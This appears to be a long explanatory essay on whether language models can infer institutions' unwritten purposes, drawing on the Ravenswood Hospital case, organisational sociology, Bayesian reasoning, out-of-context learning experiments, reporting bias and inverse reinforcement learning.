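# Whether Language Models Can Infer the Unwritten Purposes of Institutions

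## Institutional purposes and how they stay unwritten

An institution's unwritten purposes are the aims that guide its work but do not appear in its documents. Hospitals, universities and newsrooms all have them, and people who join these institutions mostly pick them up on the job. A language model usually learns about an institution from its documents. Whether it can infer the unwritten aims depends partly on how it learns and partly on why nobody wrote them down.

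On 16 May 1998, fifteen-year-old Christopher Sercye was shot while playing basketball in an alley beside Ravenswood Hospital in Chicago. His friends and a neighbour asked for help from hospital workers, who said that policy barred them from treating people outside, according to CBS News' *Did This Boy Have To Die?* Nearly half an hour passed before a police officer commandeered a wheelchair and brought him in, and he died about an hour after the shooting. In *Statement on Withdrawal of Medicare Funding for Ravenswood Hospital in Chicago, Illinois*, President Clinton (1998) said the boy had been 35 feet from the hospital. He warned that the hospital would lose its funding from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, unless it made sure this never happened again.

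The policy had a sensible reason. In Hospital Peer Review's *ED controversy triggers policy changes* (1998), the hospital's president, John Blair, explained that emergency staff should look first after the patients already in the department. *Ravenswood* (1998), an article for hospital risk managers, described the policy as common to most hospitals. Yet Blair wished afterwards that his staff had gone out, and he ordered a change the next day. The Southeast Missourian quoted the family's lawyer as saying that a nurse and a guard had wanted to go. Blair, the nurse and the guard could hardly have pointed to a document in support. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had no standard requiring staff to leave the premises to give care. The county's medical examiner could not tell whether earlier treatment would have saved the boy, but almost everyone who commented took it for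 granted that a hospital exists to help people in his position.

Could a language model that had read the hospital's policies have inferred their aim, and noticed that following the policy in the alley did not serve it? Better drafting removes only some of the difficulty, partly because someone can collapse just beyond any boundary a policy sets. Under Blair's new instruction, staff were to help anyone in the immediate vicinity until paramedics took over, but somebody still had to interpret "immediate vicinity." A later "250-yard rule" did not answer all questions either, as *Hospital settles EMTALA violation for $12.5 million* noted (EMTALA is the federal law on emergency treatment).

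### Official goals and operative goals

Sociologists have long warned against relying on an institution's own account of its aims. Charles Perrow, in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), distinguished official goals, the general purposes an organisation states in its charter, annual reports and public statements, from operative goals, the ends it pursues through its operating policies. Perrow thought official goals were deliberately vague, leaving open how to achieve them and which should take priority when they compete. For example, a hospital's official goal might be excellent care for the whole community, but the number of beds it keeps for patients who cannot pay is better evidence of its operative goals.

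Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary (non-profit) general hospital. Perrow argued that every organisation has to secure capital, win acceptance for what it does, assemble skills and coordinate its members. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks is critical, and the group that handles the critical task gains power and sets the range of operative goals. In a later study of one general hospital, Perrow traced control as it passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. The official statements changed only gradually over that time. In practice, the hospital shifted from serving poor Jewish patients towards serving middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile, gave research more weight relative to teaching, and began programmes that competed with other hospitals, something it had previously avoided.

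Most of this would have been missed by someone who read only the official statements, and relying on an earlier decade's operating policies would have left a reader confident in an outdated account. James Thompson and William McEwen similarly complained in 1958 that analysts infer a goal from official documents, activity records or a spokesman's remarks and then treat it as constant, although organisations have to set their goals repeatedly.

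Operative goals and unwritten purposes overlap, but they are not the same. Some operative goals may be written explicitly in a budget. An unwritten purpose may be absent even from operating policies, and at Ravenswood the operating policy obstructed it. An analyst who inferred the hospital's goals from that policy would have concluded correctly that it put patients inside the building first, but that would not have shown what to do in the alley.

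Purposes are also hard to identify because any aim can be a means to a larger one, so no single level of description is correct. Perrow's example was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that turned from polio alone to a range of diseases. Its goal changed if that goal had been to defeat polio, but only its means changed if the goal had been medical research or simply keeping the organisation going. The same history fits all these descriptions, so an observer needs some further reason to prefer one.

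### Purposes, rules, norms and preferences

A rule requires or forbids conduct, as when it forbids staff to leave the department. A purpose is what the rule is for, so it gives staff a reason to set the rule aside in a case its drafters did not foresee. Trade unions exploit this difference when they work to rule. Employees follow every regulation to the letter, which slows the work down.

Norms are standards, written or unwritten, that members of a group expect one another to meet. Many norms serve the institution's purpose, but some work against it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company that wanted its claims staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but not when they were overpaid,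 and writing to ask which operation a surgeon had performed would have interfered with a target of paying claims within two days. New employees soon learned the informal norm "When in doubt, pay it out!" A model that picked up this norm would have learned an unwritten standard that the staff shared, but would still have missed the company's aim of paying claims accurately.

Preferences belong to individuals. A nurse may not want to walk into an alley where someone has just fired a gun, and protecting employees from such hazards was one reason many emergency departments kept their staff indoors, according to Hospital Peer Review. Anyone who studies that nurse's choices will record personal reluctance mixed with the hospital's aims. The boundary between preferences and purposes is sometimes blurred. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Perrow imagines staff who would lose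 interest in the hospital unless it did "something or other". If that something is not patient care, teaching or research, Perrow counts it as an unofficial goal of some group or individual. A preference that enough influential people share may in time become hard to distinguish from a purpose of the institution.

### Why nobody writes the purpose down

Some purposes stay unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. People write for readers who share their situation, and they leave out what those readers can fill in. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) formalizes this with a speaker and a listener who share a context, from which the listener has to infer what the speaker means. An outsider who has only the words lacks part of what the listener had. Insiders can usually state an obvious purpose if somebody thinks to ask. Texts from outside the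 institution can also help, especially those written after a breach. Clinton's statement made explicit what the Ravenswood policy had left out, that nobody should go untreated a few steps from a hospital's entrance. The hospital's own record of decisions would have been a poor guide, because staff who always stay indoors behave the same way whether they are guarding their patients or are indifferent to everyone else, and only an unusual case reveals the difference.

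Other purposes stay unwritten because they would be awkward to admit. Kerr observes that official goals offend no one, whereas operative goals win less acceptance because they specify where the money will come from and which alternative goals the organisation will ignore. In one of Kerr's examples, society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. *Dual Goals, Dual Agency* (2022) points out that hospitals must provide good clinical outcomes and also remain solvent, with no clear order of priority between the two. An administrator who stated when solvency takes priority would probably be criticised. The sociologist Warren Breed reported in the 1950s that newspapers had political slants they did not put in writing. Asking an institution directly about such purposes is likely to produce the official goal. The remedy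 is to look at its budgets, promotions and penalties, and at what it gives up when it cannot meet all its goals. This conduct also needs interpretation, since a reward scheme may reflect a mistake rather than a purpose, and an institution whose words and conduct disagree poses a separate problem.

The remaining reason a purpose stays unwritten is that nobody can articulate it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a familiar face among a thousand others, and usually cannot explain how. Polanyi was mainly concerned with science. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* summarises his argument that the informed guesses and hunches behind a discovery may aim at the truth without taking a form that anyone could state in propositions. Applying this argument to institutions is a natural extension of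 it. An experienced editor or ward sister may be able to tell good work from bad at sight but have little to say when a newcomer asks what makes it good. Being franker or hearing a better question would not help them much. They can still judge cases, though, by comparing two pieces of work, objecting to a proposed decision, or correcting a beginner. Someone else can then propose a wording of the purpose and see whether they accept it.

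It matters which of these explanations holds, because each remedy can fail unnoticed. People asked about an embarrassing aim give a fluent official answer. People asked about something they cannot articulate may invent a tidy theory on the spot that they do not follow. A single purpose can also stay unwritten for more than one reason. A hospital's readiness to ration care might embarrass its managers, while the doctors who ration it at the bedside could not state their standard even if they were willing.

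### How a language model learns from text

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. A trained model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in", an example from *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025). Developers usually then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. When a user later puts a hospital's policy manual into the prompt, the weights don't change. The manual becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and it changes which continuations are probable through the attention mechanism, a component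 that lets the model draw on relevant words from much earlier in a passage.

A model can infer more from a prompt than the prompt states. Some experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) used prompts made up of paired inputs and outputs that followed an unstated rule, such as translating a word into Spanish or giving its opposite. A tool named GOALSCOPE then put the model's intent into words, and another model judged whether the wording matched the rule. The tool relied on parts of the network that the researchers had located using only programming tasks, yet it could still express the model's intent in these different settings. This is encouraging, but a rule such as "give the opposite" fits every example in the prompt, and the researchers knew the rule in advance. An institution's decisions are noisier, and there is no answer key for checking what a model infers from them.

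A model's weights may also carry traces of institutions that no single document describes. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tests the idea that people who live under certain institutions repeat their logic in everyday discourse for generations, until it enters the language and so the training text. If so, one model should reason differently about the same dilemma in different languages. The researchers suspected that explicit institutional keywords might trigger a uniform response learned in alignment training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably, and that this response would hide any difference. They therefore added dilemmas without the keywords. The study concerns the institutions of whole language communities, not the aims of one hospital, but a model asked outright about a single institution's purpose may likewise give a stock answer even if its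 weights encode a better one.

### Three grades of success

A model might succeed at recovering a purpose in three ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Prediction is the least demanding of these: given the facts of a case, the model forecasts what the institution will decide. Prediction is easy to score, but a good score can be overrated because different rules can produce the same answers. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do, and only an unusual case, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, would distinguish the two. In a real case, an image classifier that performed well was found to recognise horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. At Ravenswood, a model that predicted that the staff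 would stay indoors would have been correct even if it had not inferred the institution's purpose.

Budding argues that language models can go beyond such conformity, because they may contain an internal structure that corresponds to a rule and causes the behaviour. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, Budding calls this tacit knowledge, in a technical sense different from Polanyi's. As evidence, Budding cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's stored association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, after which the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. A comparable finding about an institution's purpose would be far stronger evidence than a good prediction score, but much harder to obtain, since a purpose is less definite than the location of a landmark.

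Stating a purpose is a different achievement, in which the model puts the purpose into words and practitioners recognise it as theirs. Their recognition is a fallible test, because they may disown an accurate statement that embarrasses them and will readily accept an inoffensive official goal. A statement therefore deserves credit only if it is specific enough to exclude something, for instance by naming what the institution would sacrifice. It also has to use practitioners' own terms. *How do hospital goals resonate with leaders, clinicians, managers* (2026) compared one hospital's strategic plan and value statements with interviews. Clinicians and managers described the hospital's goals more through activities and tasks, such as accreditation and tools for communicating with patients, than through broad values. They might agree with a sentence written like a mission statement but learn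 nothing from it.

The most demanding grade is action, in which the model acts on the purpose, or advises others to, in a new case where the rule and the purpose conflict. The model must judge that the rule no longer serves its purpose in this case, and that departing from it will not defeat another purpose, such as the safety of the patients whom the staff would leave behind. Acting well may mean quickly telling a supervisor that the rule does not fit, rather than breaking it on one's own authority. It also does not require being able to state the purpose, since a good nurse may do the right thing and be unable to explain it. Conversely, a model may write well about the purpose of hospitals and still quote the policy when the boy's friends come to the door.

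Outcomes are a poor measure of this last ability. Nobody knows whether prompt help would have saved Christopher Sercye, and a spokesman for the hospital's parent company told Hospital Peer Review that the staff may not have understood the full scope of what was happening outside. A fair test would give the model only what the staff knew at the time. Before the test, practitioners would agree on what a competent colleague should have done with that information.

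## Inferring a purpose from text alone

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can learn about writers' goals even though it is trained only to predict words, while critics often conclude that it cannot, because nobody tells it what those goals are. The paper's reasoning is that a writer's goals and beliefs help to predict what the writer will put next. Suppose a writer sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so word frequencies offer little help in predicting what comes next. A model will do better if it can work out what else the writer is likely to believe.

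Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. After training on 10,000 articles, a small network generated new ones in similar proportions, with about a third keeping to each set of beliefs and the rest mixing them. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also make the network write as one type of author by setting its initial state to the average for that type, which worked 89% of the time. So the network represented the type of author and used that representation to generate the rest of the article.

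A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas describes, found something similar with real text. A network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One of its units learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

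An institution's purpose is harder to infer from text than a reviewer's opinion of a pair of trousers, because the reviewer is writing about their own opinion. The press officer who writes a promotion notice wants to congratulate a colleague and make the university look good, so a model has to infer what the promotion committee valued from what the officer chose to mention. Andreas admits that the theory simplifies why people write, since some text has no particular communicative intention and some comes from automated processes. Institutions produce plenty of both. Andreas also stresses that a model trained on many authors has no settled beliefs of its own and represents those of whichever author it is continuing. If so, a model that answers a question about a hospital in the style of the hospital's brochure may simply give the brochure writer's answer.

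### Weighing purposes against documents

Bayes' rule gives the inference from documents to purpose an exact form. For a candidate purpose g and documents d₁ to dₙ,

P(g | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(d₁ | g) × … × P(dₙ | g).

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the purpose g before anyone reads the documents. Each P(d | g) is the probability that the institution would produce document d if g were its purpose. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of g given the documents. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate purpose by the total over all candidates gives probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying the P(d | g) terms assumes that the documents are independent of one another given the purpose.

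Suppose that an invented university, judging by others like it, is 80% likely to reward teaching above research. Each of its promotion notices mentions grants with probability 0.9 if the university favors research and 0.6 if it favors teaching. A reader sees five notices, all of which mention grants. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of those five mentions gives 0.20 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.118, for research and 0.80 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.062, for teaching. Dividing the research figure by the total raises the probability that the university favors research from 0.20 to about 0.65, although no notice stated that research mattered more.

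The same figures show how predicting text could reward a model for making this inference. Before seeing any notices, a reader should assign a probability of 0.66 to the next one mentioning grants. After five notices, the probability is 0.80. If research is what counts at the university, a model that revises its view of the university will predict the sixth notice better than one that does not. But a model could make the same gain by learning only that this university's notices tend to mention grants, without learning why. Representing the purpose improves prediction further only when it connects different kinds of document, for instance by also helping to predict the job advertisements and the budget.

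The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. A sixth notice that left out grants would lower the probability of research back to 0.32, because such an omission is four times as likely at a university that puts teaching first. If the press office copies each notice from the last, five notices provide little more evidence than one, and one notice raises the probability only to 0.27.

If the press office mentions grants equally often whatever the committee values, both purposes predict the same notices, and the probability that the purpose is research stays at 0.20 however many notices there are. A university embarrassed by its preference for research would try to write the same notices it would write if teaching came first. Inference from recorded decisions has the same limit. A different kind of document may help, especially if whoever wrote it had no reason to hide the preference.

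When an institution's documents fit several purposes equally well, the model's answer comes entirely from its prior. A model that has read about thousands of universities can then give a fluent and plausible account of one university that only describes universities in general. This may be good enough when a purpose is unwritten because it is obvious, since most hospitals do exist to treat the sick, but it will mislead when the institution is unusual. Purposes that nobody has managed to articulate may not be among the model's candidates, and a purpose with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero whatever the documents contain.

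### Patterns that no training document states

Nobody programs a language model to carry out this calculation, so only experiments can show how closely a model approximates it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* because they worried that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave scattered hints from which a model could reconstruct it. An institution that keeps an awkward purpose out of its documents is in much the same position as this developer, so the experiments bear mainly on purposes left unwritten out of embarrassment.

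The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. They then asked the models about the pattern hidden in the examples without showing the examples again. One task gave only distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly which city this was, GPT-3.5 gave the right name (Paris, in one case) 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred, for instance to choose the food people commonly eat there.

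Three other tasks used more abstract patterns. After training on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, models could write most of the simple functions in code but struggled with more complicated ones. In a logic task, models saw only whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even, and they gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%. The third task used biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, and a university department might need decades to issue that many promotion notices. The models' answers were not accurate in absolute terms, though models trained on the more biased coin leaned towards the higher figure.

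The remaining task most resembles an institution with several unlabelled aims. Each training example came from one of two functions, and nothing in the data named them or indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. Yet even in a problem this small, it was poor at picking out the functions from a list, though it did better than the baseline.

Stronger models have since replaced both of these, and GPT-4 already beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so the failure rates are out of date. Other limits depend less on the models' age. The researchers built each dataset around a single kind of pattern, whereas most documents in an archive are irrelevant to any given question. Results also varied a good deal between training runs and with the wording of the questions.

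Most hospitals will paste their documents into a prompt rather than fine-tune a model on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the logic task when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples into its prompt. They did not let the model reason step by step before answering, which current models routinely do, so this is weak evidence about what prompting can achieve now.

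Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing the Bayesian formula because they measured both a prior and a posterior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of their replies. The researchers then put sample replies into the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked for its name and a description of its behaviour. Correct use of the formula would, on average, give the right name a higher probability after the replies than before. GPT-4o's probability rose for Pangolin but fell for Axolotl, and the smaller model identified none of the three chatbots. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming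 the chatbot. A model that reads a hospital's records may likewise describe a pattern accurately but fail to connect it with a purpose it has read about elsewhere.

Comparing prior and posterior would also be a useful check on claims about real institutions. If a model gives the same account of a university's purpose with and without the university's documents, they added nothing to the account.

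The experiments most relevant to purposes that nobody can articulate are those in which a model describes something it learned only from examples. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples that followed a policy, such as preferring risky options, but never described it. The model could then describe the policy ("I take risky options") and could also report different policies for different simulated people. Similarly, an editor who cannot explain what makes a story good can still supply hundreds of good stories, and a model trained on them might be able to describe the editor's standard. However, that standard, unlike risk-taking, may have no ready name.

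The ability also seems to be specific to each task. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with a very small addition to a model's weights, but found that the model represented it separately for each task. A model that correctly describes what it learned from a newspaper's front pages may therefore describe less reliably what it learned from the corrections column.

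Narrow data can also lead a model to broad conclusions that the data do not support. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, recalls earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure code began to misbehave in areas unrelated to programming. One hypothesis is that the models generalised from the malicious intent they identified in the code, which would be the kind of inference about an author that Andreas describes. Terry fine-tuned a model on milder data, about a hundred examples that named favourite sports teams from either the American South or coastal states. If the model inferred what sort of person supports those teams, the Southern version should have become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

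Both versions changed their political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear tilt. Both became more favourable to gun rights and to abortion. When the Southern version had to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for its support of gay marriage, it once replied, "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to voice opinions, or may have become less coherent. A model fine-tuned on a hundred of a university's notices might change its account of the university's aims for equally irrelevant reasons.

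### Traces of institutions in nine languages

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* looks for traces that institutions leave in everyday language. It tested six models on moral dilemmas in nine languages, ranging from Danish to Bengali, whose speakers' countries score very differently on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Many of the dilemmas concerned practices that people may tolerate in private but would seldom defend in an official document, such as paying an official for a permit. The study is therefore more relevant to awkward purposes than to the other kinds.

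In the first of two studies, the dilemmas stated the institutional problem explicitly, and 48,128 ratings showed no sign of the predicted pattern. The second study added versions that left the problem implicit. It mainly tested whether answers differed more between languages for these than for the explicit versions, and the result fell short of significance (p = 0.086). Answers to the implicit versions did differ more between languages than answers to purely personal dilemmas (p = 0.007), but many things besides institutions could cause that. If the hypothesis is right, answers should also differ most between languages whose speakers' institutions differ most. Across all nine languages, the correlation between these differences was weak (0.16, p = 0.21).

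The correlation rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033) when Nattavudh Powdthavee, who ran the study, excluded Chinese after seeing the results. One argument for excluding it is that other researchers have found that models give Western-leaning moral answers even in Mandarin, but Powdthavee still treats the finding as a hypothesis for a new study to test. Another reason for caution is that the correlation for explicit dilemmas was 0.38 in the first study and −0.28 in the second. Estimates that vary this much cannot establish that a model has absorbed the institutions of a language community, let alone the aims of one hospital. They also cannot establish that explicit questions trigger a stock answer, although that remains plausible.

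### Representing an aim without acting on it

Better evidence exists that models infer what an individual wants but doesn't say. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, hoping for either recognition or criticism. Both versions of a message ended in identical words, and only an earlier clause revealed the intent. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, told the two versions apart perfectly in all six small open models Kwon tested. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance on new phrasings.

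In a harder version, the sender never stated the intent but mentioned a related detail, such as that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe still identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier. In the two models where Kwon checked, stated intent was just as easy to read before developers trained the model to be an assistant. This supports Andreas's argument, because at that stage the models had learned only to predict text.

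However, three of the six models often failed to act on the intent, offering unwanted feedback on 35% to 43% of the messages that sought only recognition. Kwon could correct most of this by adjusting the models' activations along a direction related to the intent, which suggests that the models had the information but did not use it. In the one model where Kwon tried it, an explicit instruction raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced it to 45%.

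These senders left their wishes unstated because they could expect a considerate reader to understand them, so the study is relevant to purposes that seem too obvious to mention. The models were small, and a wish for praise is much simpler than the purpose of a hospital, but the result is still a reason not to judge a model by what it seems to have understood. It also suggests that telling a model to "bear the hospital's purpose in mind" may help less than naming the purpose, though somebody must already know the purpose to name it.

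### What texts leave out

All these methods rely on the text containing evidence of the purpose, but when a purpose is obvious, the text may contain very little, or be misleading. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared how often things happen with how often people write about them, and called the discrepancy reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Writers leave out what readers can fill in and dwell on what readers will find interesting. Similarly, if a hospital's staff emails discuss parking more than patient care, a count of their topics might suggest the wrong purpose for the hospital.

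Reporting bias changes what P(document | g) should be, though the Bayesian formula still holds. A hospital that takes patient safety for granted may mention it less than one recovering from a scandal, so a reader who treats every mention as a sign of commitment will rank some hospitals in the wrong order. Gordon and Van Durme also showed how text can reveal obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a hospital incident report might note that staff discharged a patient although there was nobody at home to look after her. The word "although" reveals an expectation that the discharge policy may never state. Complaints, apologies and incident reports are therefore better places to look for obvious purposes than mission statements.

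Reporting bias distorts some judgements more than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so models correctly assign them low probability, whereas text overreports unlikely events and underreports likely ones. A model might therefore learn from text what a hospital would never do, but not which of two permissible things it usually does.

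Researchers have used colours to test whether models can overcome this bias, because people rarely state the usual colour of a familiar object. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects take each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Objects with one typical colour were described with a colour word only 5.6% of the time, against 20% for objects such as cars that can be any colour. The language models' colour judgements correlated more closely with these word counts (about 0.63) than with people's answers (about 0.4). The researchers concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

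A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and got a different result. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that books most often pair with the object gives the right answer 44% of the time. The smallest version of GPT-3 scored 20%, but the largest scored 82% after seeing five worked examples, and Google's largest PaLM model scored 81%. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the word counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have picked up colours from longer passages, which counts of neighbouring words would miss. That would mean the unstated fact could be recovered from text after all.

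*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that scale helped much less in models that handle both images and text. People who caption photographs seldom mention where things are in relation to one another, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before and after. In one collection of two billion captions, only an estimated 0.1% contained real information about spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of one family of models, which varied in size and amount of training data. Larger scale did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and barely improved the handling of negation. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation.

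The title overstates the results. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the spatial test, though the best of them managed only 65% on negation. Their developers do not disclose the training data, so better data could explain their success as well as scale could, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Colours were easier because, as Kamath and colleagues observe, black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, so a model can learn the colour from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look quite different. Institutional purposes are more like the "before" phrases, since putting patients first means different things in an emergency department and a billing office. A model that has inferred the purpose from one department's documents cannot simply apply it to another.

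Asking people for the missing information worked better than scale. In a controlled comparison, Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. But asking for counts and positions added little temporal information, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. Hospital staff told to write fuller documents would probably also add more of what they already include and still leave out the obvious purpose.

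## Inferring a purpose from decisions, and why decisions are not enough

Even an institution that writes nothing about its aims leaves a record of its decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an aim from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that yields as much reward as possible. Inverse methods start with the behaviour and look for a reward that would explain it.

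A model could copy people's behaviour without inferring the reward behind it, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons to infer the reward too. Someone who knows the reward can outperform the people they observed, cope with a new environment and explain what they are doing. For instance, a hospital that opens a new wing cannot tell from its old discharge records alone whether to let patients stay longer, because the answer depends on why it used to send them home.

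To get from behaviour to reward, these methods have to assume something about how well people pursue their aims. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better action and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action).

If discharging a patient is worth two units more than keeping them, a noisily rational hospital will discharge e² (about 7.4) times as often as it keeps, or 88% of the time. An observer can reverse this calculation and infer a two-unit difference from an 88% discharge rate. Researchers make a similar inference when they fit value weights to doctors' choices. The inference goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. If a ward's doctors consistently underestimate how fast patients recover, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that they value long stays.

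### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much an observer can infer without assuming anything about the agent's rationality. They describe an agent as a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes all the agent's competence, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the policy, but to make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know all of it in advance, so that further observation could add nothing.

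Suppose a hospital discharges its patients by day three. It may want to free beds and be good at doing so. It may want to protect patients from infections that spread on wards, and be good at that. Or it may merely follow a habit, in which case its planner returns "discharge by day three" whatever the reward is, even if the reward is zero everywhere. Because a planner that ignores its reward is compatible with any reward, the policy alone cannot rule out any aim. This is the paper's first theorem, and its proof takes two lines.

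There is also an explanation that turns everything round. For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two minus signs cancel. If R rewards free beds, −R rewards full ones. The opposite planner belongs to a hospital that wants its beds full and unfailingly picks the action that serves this aim worst. That hospital also discharges its patients by day three.

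When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Any pair that fits the hospital's conduct already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines ("ignore the reward and do this") to become the habit explanation, which is therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing a pair adds even less, only two minus signs, so the exact opposite of the true explanation is about as short as the true one. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language to make any chosen explanation short.

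The paper also conjectures that the true pair is much more complex than the habit explanation, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The argument rests on the amount of detail in human error, which a full account of the planner would have to include. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

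However, a complex explanation can still be the shortest one for complex behaviour. The staff of a real hospital have aims, and the most compact account of everything they do might well mention them. The same kind of argument would also seem to prove that we cannot find the laws of physics by looking for simple explanations, because a "law" that merely lists every event always fits. These objections weaken the conjecture but do little to solve the problem of opposites. Even if the true pair were the simplest of all, it would be shorter than its reverse by a few symbols at most, and such a small difference could depend on the choice of programming language.

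Any compatible pair is enough to forecast the hospital's decisions, because they all predict the same discharges, but helping the hospital requires knowing what it wants. An adviser who thinks it wants free beds will look for ways to discharge patients on day two, while one who thinks it wants full beds and keeps making mistakes will tell it to stop discharging them so early.

### Separating beds from infection

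Unusual cases can distinguish some of these explanations. Suppose an extra day in hospital helps patients slightly because nurses can watch them, so the hospital would keep them unless it had a reason to send them home. In a normal week, beds are short and infection is more likely on the ward than at home, so freeing beds and avoiding infection are both reasons to discharge patients. The two aims lead to different decisions when the hospital is half empty but infection is still spreading on the ward, or when the hospital is full but the patient lives in a care home with an outbreak.

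| Explanation | Normal week | Half-empty hospital, infection on the ward | Full hospital, outbreak at the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants free beds | Discharge | Keep | Discharge |
| Wants to prevent infection | Discharge | Discharge | Keep |
| Follows habit | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |

Decisions from a thousand normal weeks would not show whether the hospital discharges patients to free beds or to prevent infection, but decisions from one week when it is half empty might. However, the table is based on the assumption that a hospital pursues its aim competently. If the half-empty hospital discharges the patient, that suggests it is trying to prevent infection or acting out of habit, but it could also want free beds and have failed to check the bed count.

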